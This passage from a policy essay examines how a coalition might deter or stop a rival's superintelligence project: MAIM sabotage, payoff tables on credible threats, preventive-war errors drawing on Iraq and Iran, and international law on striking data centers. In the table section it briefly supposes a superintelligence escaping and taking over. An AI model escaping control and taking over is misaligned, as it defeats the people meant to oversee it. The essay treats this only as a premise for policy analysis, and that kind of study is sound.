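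That comparison is weak in an important way because a country under MAIM has to attack first, in peacetime and on the basis of intelligence reports, rather than retaliate after a nuclear attack, when it has little left to lose and no doubt about what has happened. Sabotage that everyone notices could also start a war, while secret sabotage doesn't deter the next project. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives saboteurs cover, but a government that blames its failures on software bugs will fix the bugs and try again.

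Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence is still better than the alternatives. The original paper also answers some of the criticism in advance. Inspections would make rivals less likely to attack a harmless data center, and AI systems might one day inspect a site and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing its secrets. A ban would use the same tools. Once rivals have agreed on inspections and on what would trigger an attack, MAIM starts to resemble a treaty enforced by the threat of attack.

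MAIM is least useful against the states people usually call rogue. Hendrycks and colleagues say that clear threats have little value if "rogue regimes or extremist factions" acquire large numbers of chips, and they want to keep chips from such actors because threats may not work on them. A coalition would also struggle to sabotage a small cluster that it had not located.

A state trying to win the AI race can make the same threats. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, describes a report by the Center for a New American Security that suggested such strikes to prevent China from reaching AGI first. If Chinese leaders thought Washington would bomb their data centers and keep its own running, the threat would give them no reason to trust a ban and might persuade them to hide their chips.

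### When a threat is credible

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives two reasons for a state to stop a rival: superintelligence could give the rival unbeatable military dominance, or it could escape and take over. How much a coalition member would give up to stop a rival depends on how strongly it believes in either danger. The next table assumes that a member loses 9 in a catastrophe and 1 if the defector succeeds safely, and that any action has a 70 percent chance of working. It also assumes that the member loses 3 if it goes to war to stop the project. Sabotage loses it only 0.5 but might provoke a nuclear war, which the member considers half as bad as a catastrophe.

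| Member's estimate of the risk | Expected loss if the defector builds | Value of acting, before costs | Would it fight a war? | Highest chance of nuclear war it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.0 | No | 11% |
| 20% | 2.6 | 1.8 | No | 29% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 3.5 | Yes | 67% |
| 95% | 8.6 | 6.0 | Yes | Any |

These figures support Yudkowsky and Soares on one point, that a coalition that really expected to die would carry out threats that would otherwise look like bluffs. They write that saving humanity would justify limited military action, or even war if the other country chose to escalate. Fear has also helped governments act together in the past. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) credits fear of nuclear catastrophe with building public support for arms control. But the argument holds only if the coalition's members belong in the bottom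 half of the table, and no major government has shown that it does. A coalition whose members put the risk at 20 percent might sign the same treaty and issue the same warnings, and a shrewd leader would have good reason to doubt those warnings.

The last row is also alarming, because a member that sees a 95 percent risk would go ahead with sabotage even if it were certain to cause a nuclear war. That makes its threats very credible, but other members might not want such an ally to act on its own judgment.

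A defector with nuclear weapons can make threats of its own. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear program in the late 1940s, when it was the only country with the bomb, and attacking a nuclear power today would be far more dangerous. A member that sees a 20 percent risk would refuse to sabotage North Korea if it thought the chance of nuclear war was above 29 percent. The problem is worst if the defector is the United States or China, because either could respond in kind to almost any threat from the rest of the coalition.

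Members may also hope that somebody else will act. Suppose that six powers would each gain 6 if the project stopped, and that any one of them could stop it alone by sacrificing 3. If they decide independently, then in the only equilibrium where all six use the same strategy, each acts with a probability of 13 percent, and there is a 44 percent chance that nobody acts. With two powers instead of six, that chance is 25 percent. Greater fear of the project raises the gain from stopping it, but even doubling that gain to 12 leaves a 19 percent chance that none of the six acts.

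These figures are too pessimistic because real allies talk to each other and could decide in advance who would act and how the others would share the burden. This is a reason to keep the number of enforcers small, as the MIRI draft does with its American and Chinese council, though a small council also makes each veto more damaging.

### Acting on uncertain evidence

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro show that the threat of war to stop a rival from arming, called preventive war, keeps the peace if everyone can see who is arming. A state that started would invite an attack. If a state can arm in secret, it may hope to finish a weapon before its rivals notice. The rivals know this, and may attack without clear evidence. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to wage it against a country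 that isn't arming.

A very frightened coalition would be especially prone to this mistake. Stopping a real project is worth 6.0 to a member in the last row of the table, so a war that harms the member by 3 makes sense once the chance that the project exists reaches 50 percent. Sabotage that harms it by 0.5 makes sense at about 8 percent. A coalition that acted on suspicions that weak would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

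Mistakes would also weaken deterrence, because a leader has less reason to comply if the coalition might attack anyway. Suppose an innocent state has a 10 percent chance of suffering the same loss of 2 as a cheat. Complying is then worth −0.2, and the chance of being stopped must be above 28 percent, instead of 20 percent, to deter the first leader in the earlier table.

Better inspections are the obvious remedy, but states have reasons to refuse them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle is monitoring. Inspectors need to see enough to confirm compliance, but what they see may help an enemy attack the state they inspect. Arms control is possible only if some level of access satisfies both sides, and often none does. Data centers could be difficult because the same buildings may hold military secrets and inspectors would learn where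 to strike. The automated inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would help because they reveal less.

Iraq shows how these problems can combine. Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of March 2003 as their main example, and Coe and Vaynman also study Iraq's weapons programs. The United States and its allies invaded largely because they believed Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build a nuclear one. UN inspectors had returned in November 2002 and found no sign of a revived nuclear program. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to search for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and never restarted its nuclear program.

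Coercion through sanctions, inspections and occasional bombing had therefore led Saddam to give up his weapons, but he gained little because his enemies didn't know they were gone. He had kept the first round of destruction secret and then obstructed inspectors for years. He later told American interrogators that he had feared looking weak to Iran. He also had reason to suspect the inspectors, since American intelligence had used the UN inspections of the 1990s to gather information about his security services.

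A coalition enforcing a ban on superintelligence could make the same error. The state it suspected might be hiding an embarrassing weakness, a conventional weapons program or nothing. Chips are easier to count than vials of nerve agent, but a government still can't easily prove that it has no secret data center. The Iraq war also did lasting damage to the credibility of claims that a hostile state is secretly building a catastrophic weapon.

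### The strikes on Iran

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran on June 22, 2025, as evidence that governments already enforce bans in this way. American bombers hit nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, nine days after Israel had begun its own attack. Iran was a member of the NPT. American intelligence agencies had said in March that it was not building a nuclear weapon, though it had enriched far more uranium than a civilian program needed. The strike is therefore a good precedent for the MIRI draft, which also disregards what a state says it intends.

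It is less clear that the strike worked. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment found that it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. The attack destroyed equipment, but it also led Iran to suspend its cooperation with the IAEA in July, so inspectors could not check what had become of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade.

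By March 2026 the United States was at war with Iran again, so a single limited strike had not resolved the dispute. This does not prove that the first strike failed, because governments go to war for several reasons at once.

The effect on Iran's motives is hard for outsiders to establish, because Iranian leaders have reasons to hide any decision to build a bomb. But Kim Jong Un took the war as a reason to keep his own nuclear weapons. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam started a larger and more secret program to enrich uranium. Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack strengthened his commitment to getting a bomb.

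In the formula, such an attack has two opposite effects. It persuades other leaders that the coalition will act, which raises their estimate of s. It may also persuade them that they are unsafe without a decisive weapon, which makes b negative. If a leader who sees a 5 percent risk comes to value compliance at −0.5 instead of zero, the chance of being stopped needed to deter them doubles from 20 to 40 percent.

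An attack on an AI project could do more lasting damage than the attack on Iran did. Iran can make its own centrifuges, but a rogue state could not replace thousands of advanced chips if the coalition controlled the factories. A strike that destroyed most of its chips might delay the project by years. But the state would keep its researchers and their algorithms, and probably a copy of its best model. It would also have learned to use smaller, better-hidden sites, and improved algorithms would let it rebuild the project with fewer chips.

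### Force against a state that never joined

*Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 post on the blog Future of Citizenship, discusses how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. *Pacta sunt servanda* means that agreements must be kept, but this principle binds only the states that made them. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. A ban would therefore not bind North Korea unless North Korea consented to it.

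Coalition members also cannot give each other permission to attack. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against other states, and Article 103 gives the Charter precedence over any conflicting treaty. *Attacking Big Data*, a study from the Lieber Institute at West Point, lists three exceptions: the other state's consent, authorization by the Security Council, and self-defense against an actual or imminent armed attack. The same rules apply to sabotage serious enough to count as force.

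*Article XII* of the treaty draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter, on the grounds that threats from superintelligence are so large and fast that self-defense may require acting first. Except in emergencies, members would try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before attacking. An attacking state would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not seize territory or change the regime. These limits might reassure a leader like Saddam or Kim, who would otherwise assume that the coalition was using AI as an excuse to overthrow him.

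A military attack to stop a training run would still be hard to justify as self-defense. A training run is not an armed attack, and it may be years away from causing harm. The traditional test for acting first comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires a need for self-defense that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." A coalition that had already spent months on sanctions would struggle to meet that test. When Israel claimed self-defense after bombing Osirak, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487. The United States also claimed self-defense after its strikes on Iran in 2025, and many international lawyers rejected the argument.

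At present, even the warning that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend is legally doubtful. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. Supporters of a ban might reply that the rules on self-defense predate any technology that could kill everyone by accident, and that governments could come to regard an uncontrolled superintelligence as an imminent attack on them all. Those rules have changed before in response to what states do and what others accept.

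The laws of war would limit whether and how a coalition could attack. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that a data center is a civilian site unless it contributes effectively to military action or someone intends to use it that way. If it serves both civilians and the military, the attacker has to weigh the harm to civilians and look for less destructive methods. A data center that ran hospital systems alongside a banned training run would be harder to attack lawfully, so a government could deliberately put the two together.

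Powerful states sometimes ignore these rules, so an illegal threat can still be credible. But the coalition would lose some of its members over the illegality. Yudkowsky and Soares list Japan and Germany among the powers that would stand together, yet Japan's constitution renounces war, and German troops need their parliament's approval to fight abroad.

The Security Council offers a lawful alternative. It can declare a situation a threat to peace, impose obligations on every state and authorize force against a state that refuses to comply. In 2004 it imposed such obligations through Resolution 1540, which requires all countries, including those outside the relevant treaties, to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. A similar resolution could extend a ban on superintelligence to states that never joined. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a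 resolution, so the Council could authorize force against North Korea or Iran but not against the United States or China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence.
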